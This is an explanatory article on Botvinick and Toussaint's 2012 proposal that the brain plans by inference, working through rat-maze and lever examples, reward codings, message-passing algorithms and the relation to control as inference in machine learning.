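# Planning as inference: Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint's 2012 proposal

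## What did Botvinick and Toussaint propose, and why?

Planning as inference is a method of choosing actions in which a decision-maker assumes that reward will come, then works out which actions make that assumption most plausible. Computer scientists had been developing versions of the method since the 1980s. In October 2012, the cognitive neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, then at Princeton, and the roboticist Marc Toussaint, then at the Freie Universität Berlin, suggested that the brain may also plan this way.

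Botvinick and Toussaint made their proposal in *Planning as inference*, a four-page Forum article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They ran no new experiment. The simulations they show come from Solway and Botvinick's *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, a 35-page paper published in *Psychological Review* the same year. That paper also supplies much of the detail that the shorter one leaves out.

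### Habits and goal-directed action

The argument starts from a distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. A situation triggers a habit directly, because reward followed that action there in the past. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it predicts what the action will bring about and how much that outcome is worth to it now. Solway and Botvinick point out that goal-directed action requires two separate bodies of knowledge, one about what leads to what, which the psychologist Edward Tolman called a "cognitive map", and one about the present value of each outcome.

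A rat pressing a lever out of habit looks just like a rat pressing it for the food. Experimenters tell them apart by outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to pull a chain for one food and press a lever for another. The experimenter then lets the rat eat its fill of one food and offers it the chain and the lever again, usually without delivering any food, so that it can't learn anything new during the test. A rat that now neglects the action that produced that food must be combining its knowledge of what the action produces with the food's reduced value. A rat acting from habit carries on as before. The test also works for sequences of actions. In one experiment that Solway and Botvinick describe, rats got sucrose for pressing the right lever and then the left, and polycose for the opposite order. After eating their fill of one, they favoured the sequence that led to the other.

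Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe behaviour that is goal-directed at first and becomes habitual with long practice. The test is less reliable when it indicates habit, because an animal or person may persist for other reasons. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the experimenter doesn't reduce the outcome's value enough, a goal-directed action will look like a habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, note that researchers have found it hard to reproduce in people the shift to habit that long training produces in animals.

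In 2012 researchers had a detailed account of how habits form. In temporal-difference learning, a learner estimates how much reward to expect in each situation and compares the estimate with what then happens. The difference, called the reward-prediction error, corrects the estimate and strengthens or weakens the tendency to repeat the action. Neurons that release dopamine appear to send such a signal to the striatum, deep in the brain. Botvinick and Toussaint saw "no corresponding story" for goal-directed action. Lesion and imaging studies had linked it to parts of the prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum, but those findings did not explain what these areas compute.

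In their 2008 conference paper *Goal-directed decision making in prefrontal cortex*, Botvinick and An credited Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan with an important step in 2005, when they noted that goal-directed choice closely resembles the "model-based" methods of computer science, which derive actions from a model of the environment. This identified the problem the brain has to solve but left open which of the many known methods, if any, the brain uses.

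The account of habits has become more complicated since 2012. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still rank the reward-prediction account among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, but they acknowledge controversy. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value. This work does not explain planning, but it makes the 2012 contrast between habits as a nearly solved problem and planning as an unsolved one look too sharp.

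### The planning problem and the older answers

What Botvinick and Toussaint want explained is how people solve Markov decision problems. Such a problem consists of a set of states (the situations a decision-maker can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the decision-maker got there. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. To solve the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

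E[R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T)],

where s₁ is the state at the first step, R(s₁) is the reward there, and T is the number of steps the decision-maker looks ahead.

A thought experiment that Solway and Botvinick take from Niv, Joel and Dayan shows why this needs planning. A rat runs a maze with two forks in a row. Two left turns lead to cheese, and a right turn at the first fork leads towards water or carrots. Botvinick and An simulated a thirsty rat by setting the value of water at 4, cheese at 2, carrots at 1 and the remaining arm at 0. The first turn brings no reward, so its value depends on what the rat can do afterwards and changes as soon as the rat gets thirsty.

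Psychology's classical studies of planning covered only a small part of this. They gave people a definite goal and moves with predictable results, as in a puzzle, whereas most real actions can fail and most real outcomes are better or worse by degrees. Operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, offers more general methods. In dynamic programming, every state has a value, which is a prediction of the reward to come. The method repeatedly updates each state's value using those of its neighbours until the values settle. The fork that leads to water ends up with a value of 4 and the fork that leads to cheese with 2, so the thirsty rat should start by turning right. Tree search reaches the same answer by simulating forwards from the rat's current position, which avoids computing values for states the rat could never reach.

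Botvinick and Toussaint regard both methods as useful, and do not argue that either fails as a description of the brain. They think a third perspective, inference, might offer additional and "possibly decisive" help, so their case rests on what inference can add.

### The proposal in words

In his 2009 survey, *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint explains the idea with an example. Someone walks past an advertisement for ice cream, imagines eating an ice cream at some point in the future, and fills in the steps between now and then.

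Suppose that a kiosk to the left is open nine days in ten, a shop to the right is open three days in ten, and the walker is initially equally likely to turn either way. The walker's generative model is an internal model that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Turning left and getting an ice cream has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Turning right and getting one has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the sequences that end without ice cream share the remaining 0.40. Conditioning means taking one of the events as given. If the walker conditions on eating an ice cream, the sequences without ice cream are ruled out, and the probability of having turned left becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This is a posterior probability, which means it has been updated to reflect something the walker has observed or assumed.

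The walker does not have to be optimistic. If both places opened only a tenth as often, the posterior would still be 0.75, because the walker uses the assumption only to compare the two turns.

Botvinick and Toussaint replace the ice cream with reward and the single turn with a whole policy. Their decision-maker has a generative model of actions, the states that follow and the rewards those states bring. It could use this model for tree search, by sampling possible futures, but it can also condition on reward and reason backwards to find the policy under which that reward is most probable. A single pass usually yields only a partial preference, like the 0.75 above, so most methods use each result as the next starting point and repeat until the policy stops changing.

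### Why they found it attractive, and what they left open

Much of the proposal's appeal is that it treats planning and perception alike. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described vision as unconscious inference, and many later theories do too. In these theories, the visual system has a generative model of how scenes produce images on the retina, which gives the probability of an image given a scene. It inverts this model with Bayes' rule, the formula used in the ice-cream calculation, to get the probability of a scene given the image. If planning inverts a model of how actions produce reward, the same principle could explain both. Botvinick and Toussaint cite the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who had already applied a common set of ideas to perception and planning. The argument for a shared principle is stronger the more one expects the brain to reuse one kind of computation.

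They also point to results in robotics, where planning as inference had found good solutions faster than older techniques and had handled some problems that otherwise looked intractable. Toussaint concedes in the survey that in the simplest case, an ordinary Markov decision problem, this "rather fancy, complicated new theory" ends up very close to policy iteration, a classical algorithm. The gains come with richer problems, such as those with many interacting variables or with states that the decision-maker cannot observe directly. Brains certainly face such problems, but a robot's success shows that the computation is practical and is little evidence that neurons perform it.

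The last reason is anatomical. Solway and Botvinick had matched the parts of the generative model to particular brain areas, and some units in their simulated network behaved much like neurons other researchers had recorded in monkeys.

Botvinick and Toussaint write that most work on planning as inference had so far been theoretical, and that the necessary next step was to find and test predictions that distinguish it from other accounts. They add that existing work had not fully dealt with the limits on human planning. People have limited mental capacity and cannot evaluate every possible course of action exactly, so they use rules of thumb and settle for plans that are good enough.

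They suggest sampling as the remedy. A planner could draw a limited number of cases from the generative model and estimate the probabilities from those, much as a pollster estimates opinion from a sample. Other researchers had already proposed sampling to explain how people sort things into categories and why neurons fire so irregularly. Botvinick and Toussaint do not develop the suggestion, and it may make their own next step harder. They describe sampling futures from the model as essentially tree search, so a planner that infers from a few samples could be difficult to tell from one that searches a small tree.

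### How the authors came to the idea

By 2012, Botvinick had been building computational models for at least a decade. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the brain detects when a task calls for more control by monitoring for conflict in its own information processing. They supported this with two modelling studies, one of which linked a measure of conflict back to control and reproduced several behavioural effects.

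In 2004 Botvinick and Plaut turned to routine action. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, they modelled everyday action sequences with a recurrent neural network, which keeps track of where it is in a task through its own ongoing activity. Earlier models had used a hierarchy of separate processing units for this. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, objected to the view that goals are by-products with no causal role in routine behaviour, and defended explicit goal representations. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken several superficial implementation details for fundamental theoretical issues.

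Hierarchical reinforcement learning brought Botvinick closer to planning. In this branch of machine learning, a learner groups actions into reusable routines. For example, grasping a spoon, scooping up sugar and emptying it into a cup become "add sugar". Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) applied the method to psychology and the brain in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, but they modelled the habit-like system. One reason they give is that researchers had not yet explored the principles of model-based search as fully, either in computation or in the brain. They do sketch how a planner might use such routines to look ahead without considering every small step.

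The journal accepted that paper in August 2008, and the same year Botvinick and An took up the neglected side directly. Their model conditioned on reward to choose between two levers, one that brought a food worth 2 and one that brought a food worth 1, and it settled on the first. When they cut the value of the first food to zero, the model switched levers, as a goal-directed rat would. With changes to the maze or the rewards, the same approach reproduced the detours that rats take around barriers and their use of what they had learned about a maze before it held any food. The models of 2001 and 2004 were already computational, so the change was in subject, from the control of routine behaviour to the choice of actions for their outcomes.

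Toussaint came to the idea from engineering. At Edinburgh, Toussaint and Storkey showed in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (2006) how to translate the problem of maximising expected reward exactly into one of inference, so that planners can use any inference technique. Toussaint moved to Berlin in 2007 and applied the approach to robot movement. The model's variables are a robot's postures and motor commands at successive moments. The planner conditions on everything that should be true of the movement, for instance that the hand reaches a certain point while the robot keeps its balance and hits nothing, and infers the postures and commands in between. Toussaint reports that, for a reaching task with a robot that could move in 30 independent ways, a near-optimal movement of 200 steps took about one second to compute.

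By then each had noticed the other's work. Botvinick and An suspected that their algorithm might be formally equivalent to the one from Edinburgh. Toussaint cited their paper as making a very similar argument about cognition, and added that the hypothesis about the brain should be considered tentative until there was more evidence.

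## How can assuming a reward produce a plan?

### Reward as a yes-or-no event

The walker in the ice-cream example either gets an ice cream or doesn't, so it is clear what to assume. But most rewards vary in size, so a planner must decide how much reward to assume.

Solway and Botvinick reject assuming the largest reward in the problem because that reward may be out of reach. Its probability would then be zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Assuming the largest reward can also lead to a bad choice when that reward is possible. Botvinick and An simulated a choice between two fair coins. One pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails, while the other pays $2 for heads and costs $3 for tails. Only the second coin can pay $2, so a planner that assumed a $2 win would be certain to pick it. That coin loses 50 cents a toss on average, while the first gains 50 cents.

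Solway and Botvinick therefore introduce an event that either happens or doesn't, and use its probability to represent the size of the reward. For a state s with reward R(s),

p(reward event | s) = 0.5 × (R(s)/Rmax + 1),

where Rmax is the size of the largest reward or loss in the problem. A reward of Rmax gives a probability of 1, no reward gives 0.5, and a loss of Rmax gives 0. A food worth half of Rmax gets 0.75 even if the rat is certain to receive it, because the number measures how good the food is and not how likely.

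The probability of the reward event is linear in reward, so if an action can lead to several outcomes, the event has probability 0.5 × (expected reward/Rmax + 1). The action with the highest expected reward therefore also makes the event most probable. For the two coins, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, so the planner takes the first coin.

Solway and Botvinick compare this coding, which may look contrived, to a psychological theory in which an item's value is the probability that a person would prefer it to another item drawn from memory. The reward event would then be a win in such a comparison. The drawback is that the share of wins depends on how an item ranks among the others, so it need not increase linearly with R.

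### Working backwards to a lever

Solway and Botvinick return to the rat with two levers, where the left brings a food worth 2 and the right a food worth 1. Rmax is 2, so the reward event has probability 1.00 after the left lever and 0.75 after the right. Bayes' rule gives

p(policy | reward event) ∝ p(reward event | policy) × p(policy).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The planner calculates the right-hand side for each policy, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the rat starts with no bias, p(policy) is the same for both levers, so the policy most likely to produce a reward is also the most probable policy once a reward is assumed. The planner can therefore find the policy that earns the most by inferring which one best explains a reward.

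With starting probabilities of 0.5, the left lever gets 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.5 and the right gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Dividing by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.43. The rat could stop here and press the left lever. Solway and Botvinick instead feed 0.57 and 0.43 back in as new starting probabilities and assume reward again. The left lever rises to 0.64 on the second pass and 0.70 on the third. After n passes, each policy's probability is proportional to

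p(reward event | policy)ⁿ × p(policy),

where p(policy) is the probability it started with. By the sixteenth pass, the left lever has reached 0.99.

### Why one pass can fail

One reason to repeat the calculation is that the rat may start with a bias towards the wrong lever. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 of pressing the right-hand lever, when the left is better. A single pass only lowers this to 0.87, so the rat would still probably press the wrong lever. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the left lever by 4/3, so after eight passes the left lever is the more probable choice. Enough passes can overcome any starting bias short of complete certainty.

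A deeper problem is that a single pass of inference can favour the wrong first action when a plan has several steps. To a hungry rat in the maze with two forks, the cheese is worth 4, the empty arm beside it 0, the carrots 3 and the water 2, so the best plan is to turn left twice. But before the rat has planned its second turn, it is equally likely to go either way there. The left side is therefore worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average and the right side (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so a single pass favours turning right at the first fork.

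Further passes correct the mistake. In a simplified version that counts only the reward at the end of the maze, the probability of turning left at the first fork starts at 0.50, falls to 0.47 by the second pass, and rises to 0.51 by the fifth. Over the same five passes, the probability of turning towards the cheese at the second fork climbs from 0.50 to 0.82. As that turn becomes more certain, the value of the left side approaches 4, while that of the right side approaches only 3.

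Solway and Botvinick prove that the procedure reaches the best plan if it runs long enough. Nothing follows the last step, so the best action there gains probability on every pass. Once that action is nearly certain, the planner correctly compares the actions at the step before, and so on back to the start.

In a mean–max conflict, one side holds the best single outcome and the other has the better average. If people plan this way, the temporary preference for the wrong side should make them choose it more than half the time when they have to answer quickly. Unfinished planning alone would leave them guessing, and they would be correct about 50% of the time. Solway and Botvinick also expect the neural activity that represents the choice to lean one way and then the other.

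The reversal should not appear in every two-step problem. In another simulation, climbing a barrier on the left side subtracts 2 from the total. The best total on the left is now 2, so the right side has both the higher average and the higher maximum. The model then settles the first turn before the second, the opposite of its order in the original maze.

Some other planning methods would not produce the reversal. A rat that works backwards from the outcomes chooses the second turn first, so it compares 4 with 3 from the start. Solway and Botvinick say the same of a search that follows each path to its end before trying another, but they concede that methods which update all steps in parallel might behave like theirs. A tree search that begins by averaging a few random runs through the maze would also favour the right side at first. Finding the reversal would therefore rule out some kinds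 of planning, but it would not show that the rat plans by inference.

### Is repeated inference still inference?

One objection to the formula with the exponent n is that the rat has imagined reward only once but counts that observation again on every pass. Multiplying by the same probability n times would be right if the rat had received reward on n separate occasions. If the two levers had reward probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, the rat would still become 99% certain of the left lever after about 460 passes, without learning anything new. On this view, the procedure is a search for the best policy that uses Bayes' rule only to move from one guess to the next.

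Solway and Botvinick reply that the passes need not be identical. They draw on theories in which a decision-maker gets a slightly different value each time it evaluates the same outcome. Each pass then uses a new, noisy estimate of how good each food is, and averaging many estimates is a sensible way to reduce the noise.

Solway and Botvinick compare this to a standard perception experiment in which a person watches a cloud of moving dots and judges their main direction. Each moment provides weak evidence, and in evidence-integration models the person adds it up until one answer reaches a threshold. The observations vary in the dot experiment while the rule for interpreting them stays fixed, whereas in the planning model the observation is always "reward" and the estimate of how well each lever explains it varies. They point out that the two cases are mathematically the same.

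In the lever example without noise, each pass adds log(1.00/0.75), or about 0.29, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the left lever. With a threshold of 2, which Solway and Botvinick use in one simulation, the rat decides after seven passes, when the left lever has a probability of 0.88. Noise makes the total rise and fall, so the rat sometimes chooses the wrong lever. It takes longer and errs more often when the foods are close in value. For a single choice between two options, this procedure has the lowest possible error rate for a given average decision time.

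The reply works for single choices with noisy values, but not for the maze, because Solway and Botvinick switched off the noise in that simulation. The repeated passes there are a form of search, adjusting the first turn to fit the second. Solway and Botvinick also acknowledge that their result about speed and accuracy does not extend to sequences.

An image on the retina is real evidence, and a visual system can stop once it has the posterior. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) describes a planner that also stops there. It treats the policy as the unknown and uses expected reward to define a posterior over policies. The posterior determines how often the planner takes each action, so the planner does not have to settle on one best policy.

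### Why the planner becomes optimistic

The assumption of reward changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as those of policies. Solway and Botvinick noticed this while simulating an experiment in which rats could press a lever or pull a chain. The lever brought a preferred food 5% of the time, and the chain brought a less preferred food equally often. The rats favoured the lever. The experimenters then delivered the preferred food 5% of the time whatever the rats did, and the rats shifted to the chain, which could still earn them extra food.

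The simulation gives no food a value of 0, the less preferred food 1, the preferred food 2 and both foods together 3. Rmax is therefore 3, and the reward event has probability 0.50 after no food and 0.83 after the preferred food. In the first phase, a planner that presses the lever and assumes reward gives the preferred food a probability of

(0.05 × 0.83) / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.08.

The true probability is 0.05. The planner still chooses correctly because it compares the two actions by how probable they make the reward event, and it uses the true probability to calculate this. The reward event has a probability of 0.517 with the lever and 0.508 with the chain.

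Solway and Botvinick consider this optimism an especially distinctive prediction, since ordinary dynamic programming never assumes reward and so does not distort the odds. They relate it to the "illusion of control". In a 1975 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who picked their own lottery ticket were more confident of winning than people who received one at random. The usual explanation is that choosing makes people feel they can influence the result. In the planning model, choosing would itself raise the estimated chance of winning.

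The prediction is hard to test because the neural network version of the model contains both optimistic and accurate estimates of outcomes, so a person who reports accurate odds would not refute it. The size of the effect also depends on how the model scales rewards. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, give the worst reward a probability of 0 and the best a probability of 1. On that scale, getting no food in the rat experiment would have a reward probability of 0, so assuming reward would rule that outcome out. The planner would raise the probability of getting food from 0.05 to 1 and would still correctly choose the lever. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the error, but it can't predict the size without independent evidence about the scale.

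Some other versions of planning as inference need to correct for optimism. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes one correction, which takes into account that a planner cannot control chance events.

### Passing messages forwards and backwards

Botvinick and Toussaint illustrate their proposal with an algorithm adapted from Toussaint and Storkey. It treats the policy as a setting to adjust, whereas Solway and Botvinick treat it as something to form a belief about. The algorithm adjusts the policy using expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical technique. It estimates which states and actions led to the assumed reward, given the current policy, then changes the policy to make that reward more probable, and repeats.

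Reusing the same data in every round is normal in this technique because the aim is to find the best setting, not to accumulate evidence. The objection about counting one observation many times therefore does not apply. However, this means the algorithm is explicitly an optimisation method that uses inference as one of its steps.

Each round has three parts:

1. Forward messages start from the present state. They give the probability of being in each state at each later step, if the decision-maker follows the current policy.
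2. Backward messages start from the reward. They give the probability of reaching it from each state. Multiplying the forward and backward messages for a state, and rescaling, gives the probability that the decision-maker passed through it on the way to the reward.
3. The policy update multiplies the current probability of each action by the probability of reward if the decision-maker takes that action and then follows the old policy. Rescaling the results gives the new policy.

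In the simplified maze, the first forward messages give each of the two later forks a probability of 0.5. The backward messages are 0.75 for the left fork and 0.81 for the right. The update lowers the probability of a left turn at the start to 0.48 and raises the probability of then turning towards the cheese to 0.67. By the third round, a left turn at the start is more probable than a right turn.

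In Solway and Botvinick's procedure, the first pass raises the probability of turning towards the cheese to only 0.58, because the procedure includes the possibility that the rat went right and never reached the fork. In that case, the reward is no evidence about the turn there. The two algorithms reach the same plan here by different steps, so the equivalence that Botvinick and An suspected is not exact.

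### Rewards that may come at any time

The maze has one reward, at the end. In many problems rewards can come at any step, so it is unclear which one the planner should assume. In his survey, Toussaint warns that assuming reward at every step gives the wrong answer, because the probability that independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities, and the planner wants the largest sum. Suppose one plan gives the reward event a probability of 0.5 at each of two steps, and another gives it 0.9 and then 0.2. The second plan has the larger sum, 1.1 against 1.0, but the first has the larger product, 0.25 against 0.18. Coding rewards exponentially is one way to turn sums into products.

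Toussaint and Storkey instead imagine a collection of worlds that end after different numbers of steps, with a single reward event at the end of each. The planner doesn't know which world it is in. It gives the world that ends at step T a probability of (1 − γ)γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the first three worlds have probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.081. Averaging over all the worlds gives

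p(reward event) = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the expected rewards at each step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum in brackets is the total that a planner with discounting wants to maximise. The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so the policy that makes the reward event most probable also earns the most. Toussaint and colleagues compare this to an agent that has a probability of 1 − γ of dying after each step and must act without knowing how long it will live.

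The planner can cover every world with one forward and one backward sweep of messages, because forward messages do not depend on when the world ends and backward messages depend only on the number of steps left. For example, combining the forward messages for step 3 with the backward messages for 4 steps left covers the world that ends at step 7. Solway and Botvinick handle several rewards by averaging the reward events over a fixed number of steps, which amounts to the same idea with every step equally likely.

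Toussaint and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze of 15 by 20 squares where touching a wall ended the attempt. The shortest of three routes ran through a narrow passage between walls, another went through a doorway, and the longest was safe. The agent's probability of reaching the goal was 0.000015 when it moved at random. Over four rounds, this rose to 0.17, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.61. The algorithm also produced a probability for each possible arrival time, with separate peaks for routes of different lengths.

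The method ends up so close to classical planning because of its backward messages. Averaged over all the worlds, these messages equal the state values of dynamic programming multiplied by 1 − γ. If the planner switches completely to the best action in each state, instead of shifting its probabilities gradually, each round changes the policy exactly as a round of policy iteration would. In a larger maze of 100 by 100 squares, Toussaint and Storkey needed fewer calculations than the classical methods because they used the forward messages to find states that the planner could ignore. They add that a similar shortcut could probably help the classical methods just as much.

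The equivalence also matters for the mean–max prediction. Starting from random turns in the two-fork maze, policy iteration turns right in the first round and left in the second. An early preference for the wrong side could therefore come from a planner that never assumes a reward.

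## How does the proposal relate to control as inference in machine learning?

Control as inference is a machine-learning framework that derives policies by conditioning on success. Botvinick and Toussaint's 2012 article brought an idea already used in machine learning and robotics into cognitive science. Planning as inference and control as inference both assume success and reason back to actions, but they usually turn reward into a probability differently, which can change which action a planner chooses.

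### A shared ancestry

In 1988 Gregory Cooper showed how to make decisions by inference in influence diagrams, which are graphs of choices, chance events and payoffs. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (Wu and Khardon, 2022) traces one family of methods to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1997 work. Many of these methods weight each possible sequence of events by its reward and shift the policy towards those with the most weight. In 2003 Hagai Attias planned by looking for the single most probable sequence.

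Another line of work came from control theory. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* credits Emanuel Todorov with showing, in 2006, that inference can solve a class of control problems in which the controller is penalized for pushing a system away from what it would do if left alone. Bert Kappen and colleagues worked on the same connection, as did Konrad Rawlik, Toussaint and Sethu Vijayakumar. Botvinick and Toussaint take their most general statement of the planning problem from the work of these last two groups, which is partly Toussaint's own.

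In that statement, a planner compares two probability distributions over states and actions. The first describes what the planner would do under its current policy, and the second describes what it would do given that reward comes. The planner changes its policy to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution q is from another, p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

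The ice-cream walker starts with a 0.5 probability of turning left, and assuming an ice cream raises it to 0.75. Counting only the turns, the divergence is 0.14. If the walker adopts 0.75 as the new policy and assumes an ice cream again, the posterior is 0.90 and the divergence is 0.09. After another round the divergence is 0.04, and it approaches zero as the walker becomes certain to turn left.

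Machine-learning researchers now count the article as part of this history. *An inference perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* lists it among works on planning, alongside those by Attias and by Toussaint and Storkey.

### Levine's synthesis

By 2018 the field had several derivations of much the same method under different names. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought them together in a tutorial that became the standard reference. It adds to each step a success variable, which is true or false, with

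p(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. This is a proper probability only if no reward is above zero. Levine points out that one can subtract the largest reward from all of them, or treat the exponentials as weights, because only their ratios matter.

With an exponential coding, the planner can assume success at every step, because exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂). The same assumption would give the wrong answer under a linear coding. The posterior probability of a whole sequence is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. If every action has a predictable result, the sequence with the most reward is the most probable, and a sequence becomes about 2.7 times less probable with each unit of reward it loses.

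The resulting policy does not settle on the best action. In a predictable world it maximises

E[Σ (r(s, a) + H(π(· | s)))],

where π(· | s) gives the probabilities of the actions in state s. H is their entropy, a measure of randomness that is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for an even choice between two actions. The planner therefore gives up some reward to keep its behaviour varied. A number called the temperature multiplies the entropy term and sets the rate of exchange. As the temperature falls towards zero, the policy approaches the one that simply earns the most.

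In the Solway–Botvinick model, the number of passes, n, acts as an inverse temperature. The model's factor p(reward event | policy)ⁿ equals exp(n × log p(reward event | policy)). For a single choice with no starting bias, this is Levine's formula with the logarithm as the reward and a temperature of 1/n. A rat that stops after seven passes therefore chooses as randomly as a planner with a temperature of one seventh. Solway and Botvinick treat this randomness as the result of unfinished deliberation, whereas in control as inference it is part of the goal.

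Control as inference appeals to machine-learning researchers for practical reasons: its policies explore by continuing to try different actions, and the method combines easily with neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that researchers can use the same model to infer which rewards would explain observed behaviour. The survey calls the framework probabilistic inference in the sense of "computation, not statistical inference". The planner calculates with probabilities but learns nothing new about the world by assuming success.

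### A safe action or a gamble

An invented example illustrates the effect of the exponential. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.8.

| Score | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Linear coding | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Exponential coding | 2.72 | 3.56 |
| Exponential coding, odds held fixed | 2.72 | 2.23 |

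Linear coding, with Rmax = 2, gives 0.5 × (1/2 + 1) = 0.75 for the safe action and 0.5 × (0.8/2 + 1) = 0.70 for the gamble. Exponential coding gives exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe action and 0.4 × exp(2) + 0.6 × exp(0) = 3.56 for the gamble, so the planner chooses the gamble. It would choose the gamble whenever the chance of winning is above 0.27, although the gamble has the higher average reward only when that chance is above 0.5.

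If we assume success, the probability that the gamble wins rises from 0.40 to 0.57 under linear coding and to 0.83 under exponential coding. This optimism does not affect the choice under linear coding, but exponential coding makes a payoff of 2 count for far more than twice a payoff of 1, so a good outcome can outweigh a more likely bad one.

Levine describes the fault as assuming that the agent can influence the world's probabilities as well as its own actions, and warns that this can lead to disastrous choices. The remedy is to hold those probabilities fixed during inference and change only the policy. The planner then averages each action's payoffs before taking the exponential, which gives exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe action and exp(0.8) = 2.23 for the gamble. It takes the safe action with probability 0.55 and the gamble with probability 0.45. At a temperature of 0.1, it would take the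 safe action with probability 0.88.

This remedy has the same form as the problem that the 2012 article describes. The distribution over what a planner would do under its current policy already reflects the world's real odds, and the planner brings it as close as it can to the distribution that assumes success. Levine concedes that the remedy is "a bit unsatisfying", since the planner no longer finds the answer just by conditioning on success.

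Tolpin avoids the fault by giving each policy a weight of exp(expected reward). In a single choice this agrees with Levine's corrected method, but the two can differ when a planner returns to the same state. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives no reward and either ends the task or leads back to the start. Tolpin's method gives the rewarded action a probability of 0.73, however often the other leads back. If the other leads back nine times in ten, solving Tolpin's equation with an entropy bonus gives the rewarded action a probability of only 0.22 on each visit, because the planner can collect the bonus again each time it returns.

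Some machine-learning work codes reward without exponentials. Wu and Khardon code it linearly, as a fraction of the largest possible reward, and remark that the exponential version solves "a slightly different problem". *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses methods that condition on yes-or-no success at the end of a task. These methods keep the agent's behaviour that led to success and use it as the next policy, which is what the ice-cream walker does in one pass.

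Other recent work builds on the exponential version. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) starts from it to learn reusable routines like those in hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Follow the Winners* (2026) places a method for reinforcement fine-tuning in the same tradition and cites Toussaint's 2009 work. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains an existing model further by rewarding its outputs. In neuroscience, *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* also uses the exponential to define success.

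### Several calculations under one name

Even with the coding settled, "inference" can mean several things. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that researchers had used "planning as inference" for different calculations:

- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable sequence of actions and outcomes.
- Marginal inference adds up the probabilities of all sequences, as the ice-cream walker does.
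- Marginal MAP inference finds the fixed list of actions that does best when averaged over everything the world might do.

Exact planning means finding the best policy, and a policy can react to what happens. Imagine a light that turns red or green at random, after which pressing the button of the same colour gives a reward of 1. A planner with a policy can wait for the light and always get the reward. A planner that must list its actions in advance gets it half the time. If the colour were predictable, the list would do as well as the policy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove more generally that MAP and marginal MAP inference match exact planning when every action has a predictable result, but can do worse when outcomes are uncertain. Predictable results aren't enough for marginal inference, but it is sure to choose the best actions if the reward is also all or nothing.

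Their own method is a form of inference that gives the same answer as exact planning. It scores a policy by

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where λ sets the planner's appetite for risk. In the invented example, the safe action scores 1 at every λ. The gamble scores 1.27 when λ is 1, 0.85 when λ is 0.1, and 0.80, its average payoff, as λ approaches zero. Shrinking λ is therefore another way to remove the preference for gambles, and it adds no randomness to the policy.

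Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 small generated planning problems, each with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step, and varied how predictable the outcomes were. Because the problems were small, they could compute the exact answer for each kind of inference. They also ran value belief propagation, an approximate, message-passing version of their method that can handle larger problems. In the least predictable problems, it beat every other kind of inference, even those computed exactly. In the most predictable ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP inference did better, because the benefit of accounting for uncertainty was too small to outweigh the approximation errors.

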